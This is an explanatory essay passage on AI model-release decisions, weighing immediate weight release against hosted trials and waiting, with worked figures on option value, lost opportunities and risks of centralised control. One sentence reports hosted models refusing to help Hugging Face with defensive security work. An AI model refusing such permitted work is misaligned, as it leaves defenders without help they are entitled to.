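A developer that waits also gives something up. In a forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) accepts that keeping options open is often wise but thinks people apply the idea too simply. Delay usually reduces the benefits of a good action, and sometimes the opportunity disappears altogether. Waiting is better than acting now only if the decision-maker will know more later or if the action itself will become more beneficial.

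In the worked example, suppose the developer neither hosts nor publishes the model for so long that the later gain falls from 10 to 7. If it learns nothing while waiting and then releases the model anyway, the average result is −0.6, compared with 1.2 for releasing at once. For waiting to beat immediate release, the developer must learn enough in the meantime to identify more than about 38% of bad models, or about 92% to beat the hosted trial.

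The opportunity may also vanish during a trial. A government could ban the release, or users could settle on another model and never switch. If this would eliminate the whole later gain, the trial in the example is still better than an immediate release as long as the chance of losing the opportunity is below about 62%. A developer that argues for immediate release because the opportunity may vanish should therefore be able to say what would end it and how likely that is.

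For defenders, the losses from waiting can be as permanent as those from releasing. If a hospital could have used a model to find a flaw in its software, but an attacker exploits the flaw first, publishing the weights later won't recover the stolen records. Commey also lists dangers of keeping control of a model, including a break-in at the provider, political interference and a failure that affects all users at once. When he raises the harm from such events from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of combinations in which controlled access ranks first falls from about 26% to 13%.

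The argument for releasing early is strongest when attackers already have an adequate substitute and defenders do not. Withholding the weights then protects nobody from those attackers, although it may still keep the model from less skilled ones. Gated access can often give defenders what they need without publishing the weights. But it doesn't reach people the developer doesn't know or won't approve, and it may not be enough if the model is only available as a hosted service. Hugging Face, for example, needed a model on its own machines because the hosted ones refused to help.

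A trial can delay the decision indefinitely, particularly when a company earns more from hosted access than it would from open weights. Commey points out that such a company may restrict a model for longer than is good for society, just as a company that wants its model to become a standard may publish too soon. He suggests stating in advance what would reopen the decision, such as a rival's release of new weights, a sharp fall in running costs, or defenders failing to deploy the protection they promised. If one of these happened, the developer would have to review its reasons for waiting, and it might conclude that it should release the weights or keep them private permanently.
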